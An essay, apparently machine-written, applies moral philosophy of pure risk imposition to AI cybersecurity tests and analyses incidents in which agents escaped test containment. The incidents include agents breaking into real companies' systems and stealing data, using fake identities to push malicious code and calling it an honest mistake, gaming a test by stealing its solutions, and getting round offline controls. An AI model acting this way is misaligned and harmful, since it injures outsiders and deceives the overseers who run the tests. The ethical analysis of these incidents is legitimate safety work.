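# Do AI Tests Wrong the Outsiders They Put at Risk but Do Not Harm?

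## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A pure risk imposition is an act that exposes someone to a chance of harm without causing that harm or any fear or disruption. The usual example in moral philosophy is Russian roulette played on a sleeping person. Someone puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. The sleeper never learns what happened and carries on as before.

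Nearly everyone thinks that the shooter acted wrongly, and *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari 2024) observes that this judgment does not seem to depend on whether the gun went off. It is harder to say why the act was wrong. The obvious objection to firing guns at people is that bullets injure or kill them, but the sleeper was unharmed. Did the shooter wrong the sleeper, or only act badly? If the shooter did wrong the sleeper, what does the wrong consist in, given that the sleeper's life goes no worse for it?

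Tests of AI systems raise a similar question. Companies and government institutes assess how dangerous an AI system might be partly by having it try to break into computers. Suppose that during one such test the system strays from the practice network onto the internet, tries a few hundred passwords on the server of a small firm that has never heard of the test, and fails to get in. Nobody at the firm notices. The firm is an outsider, meaning that it takes no part in the test and has not agreed to it. Has the tester wronged it? Something close to this happened more than once in 2026. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), systems under test acted against real people and organisations, though AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records no resulting harm. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes such an episode from the target's side.

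The tester differs from the shooter in ways that could change the verdict. The shooter plays for fun and means to put the sleeper at risk. The tester wants to learn something worth knowing and usually hopes that no outsider will be put at risk. The risk to the sleeper is exactly one in six, but nobody has an exact figure for the risk to the firm. The tester also acts through a system that chooses its own steps. Philosophers like the roulette case because it has none of these complications. It involves no benefit to weigh, no doubt about the odds and no injury, so whatever is wrong with it must lie in the exposure to risk.

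### Harm, wrong, justification and blame

*Harm* here means ending up worse off than one would have been without the act or event in question. The term carries no moral judgment. Hail can harm a farmer, and a woman who breaks her attacker's arm in self-defence harms the attacker. By this definition the sleeper suffers no harm, or at least none that is easy to point to, though some philosophers argue that exposure to risk is itself a harm. If the sleeper had found out and spent a month too frightened to sleep, that would count as harm, but it would have come from discovering the risk. Similarly, a firm that spots the intrusion and pays its staff to change every password over a weekend has lost something, so the risk is no longer pure.

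To *wrong* someone is to breach a duty owed to that person, whether or not the person suffers harm. This is narrower than acting wrongly. A tester who ignores the employer's rules on record-keeping may act wrongly and give the employer grounds for complaint, but that gives an outside firm on the internet no complaint. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, says that a sleeper who found out what the shooter had done would think it violated the sleeper's own rights, beyond being impermissible. Smith points to three signs that usually accompany rights. No amount of pleasure for anyone could justify the act, the sleeper or a third party could use even extreme force to prevent it, and punishment would be legitimate if the shooter had no strong reason or excuse. Smith treats these signs as fallible evidence, which seems right, since states also punish acts that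 have no particular victim, such as forging a permit.

Whether an act harms someone and whether it wrongs them are separate questions. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices. Rowe writes that Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, but holds that she does not harm him, because a risk alone cannot interfere with a victim's interests. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, holds that a risk can be both a wrong and a harm, at least where someone intentionally imposes it on a person who has not consented. Both papers allow that imposing a risk can wrong someone, so a tester who shows that nobody suffered any harm may still have wronged someone.

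An act is *pro tanto* wrong when it is wrong unless strong enough reasons justify it. Maheshwari's example is driving to work. The trip puts other people at some risk, which counts against it, but the benefits to the driver and to society seem to outweigh that risk. The roulette case would also involve competing reasons if a kidnapper threatened to kill five hostages unless the shooter pulled the trigger once. The sleeper's one-in-six chance of death would count against pulling the trigger just as heavily as before, but saving the hostages would count in favor, and some people would conclude that the shooter may pull it.

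Philosophers who think in terms of rights say that someone *infringes* a right by acting against it, and *violates* it by doing so without sufficient justification. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a person who falls suddenly ill takes a life-saving drug from someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask. The taker infringes the owner's right but does not violate it. The distinction matters for AI tests because testers tend to justify their actions by citing the value of the test, which concedes that there was something to justify.

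*Blame* depends on what the person who acted knew or should have known, and on why they acted. An excuse can remove blame without making the act right. Suppose an actor rehearses a murder scene with a colleague who has dozed off, using a revolver that the props manager has sworn is a replica. The revolver is real, and one of its six chambers is loaded. The actor has put the colleague at a one-in-six risk of death, and few would blame the actor for it. Whether the actor did wrong but has an excuse, or did no wrong at all, depends largely on what "risk" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *self defense* entry describes an account on which a driver whose car is about to kill someone is not culpable, because she acts permissibly given her evidence, despite the risk she poses. If permissibility depends on the evidence in this way, the actor did nothing wrong, but if it depends on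 the facts, the actor did wrong.

### Three senses of risk

*Objective chance* is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone thinks about it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains it as a frequency or a propensity (a tendency built into the situation), rather than a degree of belief. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, illustrates the frequency version with dog walking. If the people of a country walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year, and 365 accidents with serious harm result, the chance of such an accident in an hour's walk is one in a million, even if nobody ever collected the figures.

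*The chance as the agent believes it to be* depends only on the agent's confidence. An owner who feels certain that a dog is gentle imposes no risk in this sense, however many people the dog has bitten. Burri rejects this reading as far too permissive and prefers a third.

*Evidence-relative risk* is the chance of harm given the evidence that the agent has or should have. Burri measures it by the degree of belief that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would hold on that evidence. Such a reasoner takes time to look for data, sets aside what is poor or irrelevant, and asks how the rest bears on the case at hand. Burri warns that even this reasoner often cannot justify a number for a particular dog on a particular walk, only for a broader class of dogs and walks. Testers face the same difficulty with a new AI system. They may know how often earlier systems behaved in unintended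 ways, but they are running the test because they do not yet know what this one can do.

In the original roulette case, the shooter's beliefs and evidence both put the risk at one in six. The objective chance is also about one in six before the spin, but it is zero once the cylinder has stopped with an empty chamber under the hammer. Anyone who knew all the facts would then know that pulling the trigger would hurt nobody. Now suppose that a flatmate secretly took the bullet out the day before. The objective chance of a shot is zero even before the spin, while the shooter still believes, on good evidence, that it is one in six. Maheshwari thinks most people would agree that imposing a risk of this kind is sometimes wrong, even when the objective risk is zero. Beliefs and evidence can also differ, as when a careless shooter assumes without looking that the gun is empty, though a glance would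 have shown the bullet. The believed risk is then zero, but the evidence-relative risk is higher because the shooter should have looked.

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three senses of "wrong" along the same lines. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that what the evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe were true. Parfit wanted to keep all three because he thought people who use only some of them end up in needless disagreements.

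Disagreements of that kind are easy to foresee over AI tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concerns tests in which the company and its contractor both believed that the test machines had no internet connection. A misconfiguration had left the connection live. The testers believed the chance of affecting an outsider was close to zero, but the actual chance was higher. The evidence-relative risk depends on what they should have checked, and Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet before testing among the steps that would have helped reveal the problem. At AISI, the testers had deliberately opened the connection but failed to anticipate what the systems would do with it. "We thought it was safe" and "it was not safe" can both be true, and philosophers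 dispute which sense of risk determines whether an act is wrong.

### What an AI evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Cybersecurity evaluations usually test an agent, which is an AI model that can run commands and work through many steps without a person directing each one. A common test is capture-the-flag, an exercise that human security specialists also use for training. The testers set up a network of machines, hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on one of them, and start the agent on another. They give the agent a fictional scenario, such as working for a made-up company, and tell it to break in and retrieve the flag, without prescribing a method. An evaluation run is one attempt by an agent at such a task.

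Developers release their models with two kinds of protection. Safety training shapes which requests the model will carry out, and separate filters, called classifiers, block dangerous uses from outside the model. Testers of dangerous capabilities often switch the classifiers off, and Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions that lack the model-specific safety training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a system completes a task, it demonstrates the capability, which sets a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the skill, a filter may have interfered, or the testers may have set the task up badly. Testers who want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model therefore remove as many obstacles as possible.

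Testers make their environments realistic for a similar reason. Anthropic explains that test networks commonly contain lifelike details because the aim is to learn what models could do in real settings. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. But convincing imitations make real targets harder to recognise. An agent that has met only convincing fake companies has little reason to treat a real one differently, and Anthropic adds that a realistic target is not in itself clear evidence to a model that it has left the simulation.

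So the choices that make a test informative also put outsiders at risk if anything leaks. Anthropic writes of testing without the usual safeguards: "That is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Containment means the measures that keep what an AI does in a test from affecting anyone outside it. How much openness a good test needs is a separate question. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access. This suggests at least some of the earlier exposure was unnecessary, which makes it harder to justify by the value of testing as a whole. The benefit gained by exposing outsiders is what has to outweigh the risk to them.

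### The order of questions

Someone who has to judge a test can save a good deal of confusion by taking the questions in this order:

1. What did the test expose outsiders to? This means who they were, what could have happened to them, and how likely it was, in a stated sense of "likely".
2. Did anyone suffer harm, and if nobody did, is that the end of the matter? Some accounts of wrongness look only at the harm an act actually causes, and on those the inquiry stops here.
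3. If the outcome does not settle it, was the exposure itself a harm?
4. If it was not, did it still breach a duty owed to the outsiders?
5. Would the outsiders have consented? By definition they did not, so the issue is whether an agreement that nobody asked them for can count for anything.
6. Can compensation make the exposure acceptable?
7. What did the testers have to do to contain the test, and what must they tell the people they exposed?

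We consider the value of the test after the fourth question, because it has nothing to justify until we have identified a pro tanto wrong. We leave blame until last, because a team may wrong an outsider despite checking everything it could, or may be careless and, by luck, expose nobody to risk.

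## Working out what a test exposed outsiders to

An agent that strays outside a test can leave an outsider in one of three positions. In *harm or intrusion*, the agent broke into the outsider's systems or damaged something. In a *failed attempt*, it tried to do so but failed. In *exposure without contact*, it never approached the outsider, although nothing in the test's set-up would have stopped it.

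A break-in counts as harm or intrusion even if the owner loses nothing. People can argue about whether the owner was harmed, but the property was still broken into, and that explains the owner's complaint without a theory of risk.

Failed attempts are harder to classify. Most take up someone's time, since a person has to read the message or look into the odd traffic before turning it away. Some go unnoticed, like the few hundred wrong passwords on the small firm's server, and those do meet the definition of a pure risk imposition. But the firm could object to both the chance of loss and the attempted break-in, and it is hard to separate the two complaints. A business that the agent never approached can object only to the chance of loss, so exposure without contact is the one clear case of pure risk. Incident reports rarely discuss it at length, because they list what the agents did.

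We need to sort outsiders rather than runs, because one run can leave different people in different positions. Suppose an agent offers malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone may read, use and propose changes to. The project's maintainer recognizes that the code is malicious and rejects it. For the maintainer, this was a failed attempt. The people who install the software never heard from the agent, but they would have run its code if the maintainer had been less careful, so for them it was exposure without contact.

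### AISI's evaluation of July 2026

Something similar happened at AISI, in an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026 and that AISI stopped three days later. Seven models worked on two simulated networks over 122 runs, with the internet connection deliberately left open. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the limits of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) warns against reading these as 19 separate incidents, and most of them came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

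In the most serious episode, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and a human reviewer rejected it. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent passed the problem off as an honest mistake, tried to put the code back, and continued until it had used up its computing allowance. Agents also sent files and messages to real people and left instructions where other AI systems might find them. GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model opened accounts with outside services and put attack material on a publicly accessible server, though there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

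AISI identified no resulting harm but noted that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" in contained circumstances. Its August technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), qualified the claim of no harm with "to the best of our knowledge". In October, AISI (2026) dropped that qualification and wrote that the incident had caused no real-world harm. On the same day, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described the actions as having "impacted real people and organizations".

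These statements are compatible if "harm" means something like a breached system or lost money. If it means ending up worse off, the maintainer was probably harmed a little, because vetting hostile code and answering its invented supporters takes time away from other things. GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help clear away what the agent left behind. So although the agents' attempts in AISI's evaluation failed, they slightly burdened the people the agents approached, and "no harm" is slightly too strong.

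The test put everyone else at risk without reaching them. This group includes the users of the open-source project, who came closer to harm than that may suggest. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. The group also includes people whom an agent might have approached in the other 112 runs, which had the same open connection. The runs by the five models that never strayed may have exposed outsiders to much less risk, but 44 runs are too few to show that there was none. Models that strayed in one run out of twenty would still have about a one-in-ten chance of completing 44 runs without straying.

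Some tasks in the same evaluation had faulty instructions that prohibited the only intended route to the flag. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs and tried the forbidden route in 7 of them. These are separate from the 10 runs with the 19 actions. The forbidden route ran through the simulated network, so an agent that took it disobeyed the testers but did nothing to an outsider.

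### The intrusions from Irregular's test environment

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July are different because Claude models entered real systems. The models were running in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models for their developers, and the internet connection was open by mistake. Out of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which this happened, and the systems belonged to three organisations.

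Four of the six runs hit the same company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had identified. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, gives a fuller account. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, collected users' chat histories and deleted one user's account. Both the company and its users suffered an intrusion, though the users had even less to do with the test.

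In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of them still leaked its credentials, and the model used these to intrude into that company's live database. The other 14 ran the hostile code in conditions they had set up for such code, which is closer to a failed attempt. Any programmer who might have installed the package during that hour but didn't faced exposure without contact.

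In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. The owners of the other scanned systems are hard to classify. A scan involves some contact, like trying door handles along a street, and most owners would never know about it. If a scan counts as a failed attempt, it is a very mild one.

The model had broken into a real company, and this run ended when it recognised that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic replayed the run many times from the same point, for up to ten further actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the company still fared better in the original run than anyone could have counted on. The replays are therefore better evidence of what the company was exposed to than the way the original run ended.

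The September assessment also corrected the record to four incidents and seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including a January 2026 run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model had accidentally broken its own target and repeatedly tried to give up the task, but a fault in the set-up kept it going. It then entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

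Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. By September it thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. The change affects how to estimate the risk of a similar test, because on the July explanation, clear signs of a real target should have made the agents stop. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs added, the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet kept it from following the original plan.

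Other developers' models got out of the same environment. One of OpenAI's broke into a real website that it had mistaken for part of the exercise, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI says Irregular found no impact beyond the site's own data. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and that a Meta model hacked a real third-party service. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classifies the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases as realised harm rather than hazards, on the ground that unauthorised entry is itself a harm to security and property. This definition of harm doesn't require anyone to end up worse off, but the entry is right that these intrusions were more than risks.

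Adding up the companies' announcements would give too high a total. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they all concern one underlying issue, and models from several developers attacked the same real domain. In the breached application, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. The companies' reports do not fully agree, though, because Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. It is unclear how many separate organisations suffered intrusions.

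### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose and Irregular by mistake, but the agents in OpenAI's own tests in July 2026 got round the controls meant to keep them offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they did this and then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Decoder reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, that it aimed to steal the solutions to the test, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. This was serious disruption even without any lasting damage, and Hugging Face had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

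Most of what is public about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. The main exception is the work of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying how the agents had coordinated the attack through an unsanctioned message board. They were examining the agents' conduct and did not audit what Hugging Face lost. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI has announced that METR will review its case.

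METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that an agent had hacked a third party. This result is good evidence against intrusions, but it cannot rule out that outsiders were exposed to risk without being contacted, because an open connection that no agent used leaves no victim to find. To rule that out, a tester would have to show that the agents had no way of reaching anyone outside the test.

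### What the run counts measure

It is tempting to turn these incidents into rates and compare them.

| | AISI | Anthropic (July) | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the count | 122 runs of one evaluation | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | "Advanced simulations", total not given |
| What counts as an incident | Any out-of-bounds action on the live internet, including failures | Unauthorised entry to a real system | Models taking offensive action outside the test |
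| Rate | 10 in 122, or about 8% | 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

AISI's and Anthropic's rates can't be meaningfully compared, because AISI counted failures and Anthropic counted only runs in which an agent entered a real system. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but by Anthropic's measure it would be zero in 122 on present evidence, and Anthropic's tests would look more dangerous.

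The denominators differ just as much. AISI's consists of runs on two demanding networks, all with the connection open. Anthropic's is a pool of runs it gathered for review because the model *could* have reached the internet, so it may include runs with no usable way out. Irregular observes that trouble usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a run, so each short run in the pool lowers the rate without making the long ones any safer. The corrected count of seven runs can't simply be divided by the old denominator of 141,006, because the seventh came from transcripts that the first search had missed. Dividing by 481 million would be even worse, because that total includes training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

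A rate from one test is also weak evidence about a test with another model or another task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It used a realistic but fake internet, so nobody outside was at risk. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A tester planning a difficult task for a similar model would learn more from those figures than from the rate of 6 in 141,006.

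AISI learned of the 8% only by running the test, so the figure cannot be what AISI should have believed beforehand. But it had already judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The evidence-relative risk in July was somewhere above the old estimate, but nobody has worked out how far above.

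Finally, these rates differ from the risk to any one outsider. "10 in 122" is how often an agent did something out of bounds that involved somebody or something outside the test. To work out the risk to a particular firm, we would also need to know the chance that the agent would pick that firm and the chance that it would then do damage. For most firms, the chance of being picked is tiny. For the company that shared its name with Irregular's fictional target, it was large enough that several developers' models reached it.

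### An invented test with round numbers

Nobody has those figures for a real test, so here is an invented one, the thousand-run test. Suppose an institute runs an agent 1,000 times with an open internet connection. In each run, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent acts on an outsider by trying to tamper with one of 100,000 open-source software projects. The agent is equally likely to pick any of them. One such act in 20 does damage, which costs the project £200,000.

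| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one act on an outsider | 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ | 63% |
| Chance of damage to at least one project | 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ | 4.9% |
| Expected loss across all projects | 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × £200,000 | £10,000 |
| Chance of damage to any given project | 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

The first line starts from the chance that nothing happens. Each run has a 0.999 chance of passing without an act on an outsider, so the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one such act. The second line uses the same method for damage, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance in each run (1/1,000 times 1/20).

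The expected loss of £10,000 is an average over many imagined repetitions of the whole test. About 95 in 100 repetitions would cost nothing, and nearly all the rest would cost one project £200,000. Spread over all the projects, the expected loss comes to 10 pence each.

If the agent never acts on anyone, all 100,000 projects have had exposure without contact. If it acts once and fails, one project has had a failed attempt and the other 99,999 have had exposure without contact. If it acts once and succeeds, one project has lost £200,000 and the other 99,999 have still had exposure without contact. So if exposure alone gives outsiders a complaint, a tester who has compensated the one victim still has 99,999 others to answer to.

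Two of the example's simplifications matter for real tests. One is the assumption that runs are independent. In Irregular's environment they were not, because one fault exposed outsiders to many runs at once. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the institute has left a connection open by mistake. If it has, the agent acts on an outsider in one run out of ten. If it hasn't, the agent can't reach any outsiders. The average chance of an act per run is still 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is still £10,000 and each project's risk is still 1 in 2 million. But the chance of at least one act drops from 63% to about 1%, and if the connection is open, the institute should expect about 100 acts, five damaged projects and a bill of £1 million.

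The other simplification is that all projects are equally exposed. Suppose one project shares its name with the fictional target and attracts half of the agent's acts. The chance of damage to somebody is still 4.9%, and the expected loss is still £10,000. But the risk to the project with the shared name rises to about 1 in 40, roughly 50,000 times what it was. The risk to each of the other projects falls to about 1 in 4 million.

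## Judging a test by its outcomes

The simplest way to judge a test is by what happened to the people outside it. On a strict outcome-based account, an act wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off. If an agent tries a few hundred passwords on a small firm's server and fails to get in, then on this account the tester has not wronged the firm, however reckless the test was.

This account is stronger than the roulette case suggests. Someone with a complaint can usually point to a loss and ask for compensation, but the firm has lost nothing. The account also limits the number of complaints. If the thousand-run test damages one software project, the people who run that project have a complaint, but those who run the other 99,999 do not. Negligence law also normally requires a claimant to show harm.

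The strict account is also compatible with blaming and fining reckless testers. Someone who opens a connection without considering who is on the other end shows little concern for other people, which is blameworthy whatever happens next. A regulator can also fine the tester, just as police fine drivers who speed on an empty road, because fines make future accidents less likely. So people who hold the strict account can support every safety rule their opponents support. The two sides disagree only about whether a tester who breaks a rule and hurts nobody has wronged the outsiders.

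If a test was permissible because nobody got hurt, then when we blame the tester, we seem to be blaming them for something permissible. A defender of judging tests by their outcomes can reply that we are blaming the tester's attitude. But that attitude is bad because it is a willingness to gamble with other people's property. If the gambling is not objectionable, it is hard to see why being willing to do it would be.

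### The doctor and the three drugs

A medical case further challenges the idea that actual results settle what someone ought to do. Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) made it well known, though Holly Smith's *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011) traces its structure to an earlier book by Donald Regan. A doctor can choose from three drugs to treat a patient's minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will relieve the complaint. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

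In Jackson's original case, as the philosopher Claire Field presents it, drug B is only very likely to help. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman makes its effect certain, calls the doctor Jill, and adds numbers, which Holly Smith sets out. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Calculation | Expected value |
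|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) | −25 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 1 × 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) | −25 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 1 × 0 | 0 |

Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should give drug B, even though she knows that either A or C would turn out better. If actual results settled what she ought to do, giving B would be wrong, and she would know it. Suppose that A is in fact the cure. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman explains an argument by W. D. Ross with a variant in which Jill throws a cloth over the drugs and picks one at random. If she happens to pick A, she has done the best thing she could have done and harmed nobody. A tester who runs a reckless test that happens to harm nobody is in the same position.

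Zimmerman uses the case to argue that actual results cannot determine whether an act is wrong. He reasons that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and that a conscientious Jill would give B, so giving B cannot be wrong. He concludes that people ought to choose the option with the highest expected value given their evidence.

Defenders of actual results can reply that a conscientious person may knowingly do a small wrong to avoid the chance of a much bigger one, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains. Drug B falls 10 points short of the best result, while a wrong guess between A and C falls 150 short. But the reviewer notes that it would be odd for Jill to think "I know this is wrong, but" as she gives the drug. Littlejohn, in *Critical Notice Living with Uncertainty*, suggests another reply, that Jill's duty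 to give B might be conditional on her ignorance. Similarly, an adviser who thinks a student ought to study law, but knows that the student won't, can still recommend the best philosophy programme.

Holly Smith objects that Zimmerman's kind of argument cannot establish any single account of what people ought to do. She imagines Harry, a doctor whose patient has a tremor. If Harry does nothing, the patient might lose the use of a foot, and the worst possible result is −30. With either of the two available treatments, the patient might lose the use of a hand, and the worst possible results are −110 and −160. Harry doesn't know how likely any of these results are, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks that a conscientious Harry would do nothing anyway. By Zimmerman's reasoning, expected value would then fail as a standard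 too, and some cruder rule, such as avoiding the worst possible result, would replace it.

Even if she is right, nobody in this dispute thinks Jill should gamble. Like Jill, an institute deciding whether to open an internet connection has to choose before the results exist. It needs a standard it can apply in advance, and it can't use "cause no harm" to decide which chances to take.

### Two testers and one accident

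Suppose two institutes run the thousand-run test with the same agent, settings and precautions. At the first, the agent damages a software project and costs the project's owner £200,000. At the second, it damages no projects. Each institute took a 4.9% chance of damaging at least one project, but on the strict account only the first wronged anyone.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this kind of problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that no onlooker would feel. Nagel added a driver who has neglected his brakes. That driver must blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road, but only for slight carelessness if the road stays clear. Nagel thought that we hold people responsible only for what they control yet also judge them by how things turn out, and he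 doubted that anyone could fully resolve the conflict.

Defenders of the strict account can say that both institutes are equally to blame, but that only the first has a victim to answer to. That seems reasonable when luck determines where a falling object lands, but less so when the luck lies in other people's care. In AISI's July evaluation, two vigilant people protected the users of the open-source project. Had they been less alert, AISI would have wronged those users on the strict account, even though its own behavior would have been the same.

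*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) discusses a version of this problem for self-driving cars. Luck partly determines whether a car ever meets a situation in which it might hurt someone, and further luck determines whether it then hurts anyone. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin therefore argue that all users of a type of car should share responsibility for its accidents. Thoma notes that holding the companies responsible would also avoid the unfairness. In the thousand-run test, luck likewise affects whether the agent acts on an outsider and whether that act does damage.

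### Judging the bet

On an expected-outcome account, an act is wrong if another option had better expected results given the evidence. The two institutes made the same bet, so either both acted wrongly or neither did.

To work out which, we need to know the test's benefit. Its findings are useful only if they change what somebody does, and only the benefit an open test adds over a sealed one counts in favour of opening the connection. Suppose the agent has a dangerous ability, and that if the institute finds it, the developer will fix it and prevent £300,000 of damage. A sealed test has a 40% chance of finding the ability and an open test has a 50% chance. Opening the connection raises the chance by 10 percentage points, which is worth £30,000. The expected loss to outsiders is £10,000, so opening the connection has an expected net benefit of £20,000.

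Now suppose the sealed test contains a convincing imitation of the internet and has a 49% chance of finding the ability. Opening the real connection then adds only £3,000 in benefit, for a net loss of £7,000. AISI tightened its controls after its incident, which suggests that real tests can resemble this second case.

Here is how the open test might turn out, compared with running it sealed.

| Result of opening the connection | Net result | Judged by harm alone | Judged by all actual results |
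|---|---|---|---|
| No extra finding, no damage | £0 | Nobody has a complaint | Not wrong |
| Extra finding, no damage | £300,000 ahead | Nobody has a complaint | Right |
| Extra finding, one project damaged | £100,000 ahead | The owner has a complaint | Right |
| No extra finding, one project damaged | £200,000 behind | The owner has a complaint | Wrong |

Under the expected-outcome account, all four rows get the same verdict. If the open connection adds 10 percentage points, opening it was right, even in the last row, where a project lost £200,000 and nobody learned anything. If it adds one point, opening it was wrong, even in the second row, where the test hurt nobody and produced an important finding.

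So the account condemns some harmless tests, but only because they are bad bets. On this account, the second version of the test is wrong because it leaves everyone taken together £7,000 worse off on average. No particular project has lost that money or has a special right to object. How the institute spreads the risk also makes no difference, even if half of it falls on the one project that shares its name with the fictional target. Thoma mentions the related worry that expected-value reasoning cannot favour tossing a coin over simply picking the victim when one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either.

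On the expected-outcome account, the source of the benefit makes no difference either. An extra £30,000 of profit for the tester would count as much as £30,000 of damage prevented. Likewise, enough enjoyment for the shooter could in principle outweigh the risk to the sleeper, which few people would accept in the roulette case. We might count only the benefits of what a test teaches, but then we would need a reason why outsiders don't have to bear risks for the tester's profit, and the account doesn't supply one.

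### When testers do not know that the connection is open

A test's expected results depend on which sense of risk we use. The choice matters most when testers wrongly believe their machines are offline, as Anthropic and Irregular did.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, judges what a person ought to do by the facts, including those the person could not have known. She imagines a man who comes home at nine every evening and turns on his hall light. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch causes a small lightning flash next door and badly burns his neighbour. The man is not at fault, but Thomson holds that he ought not to have flipped the switch and that he infringed his neighbour's claim against being harmed. If we knew what was about to happen, she argues, it would be weird to say that whether he may flip the switch depends on whether we warn him.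 The danger gives him a reason to leave the switch alone, even if he doesn't know about it.

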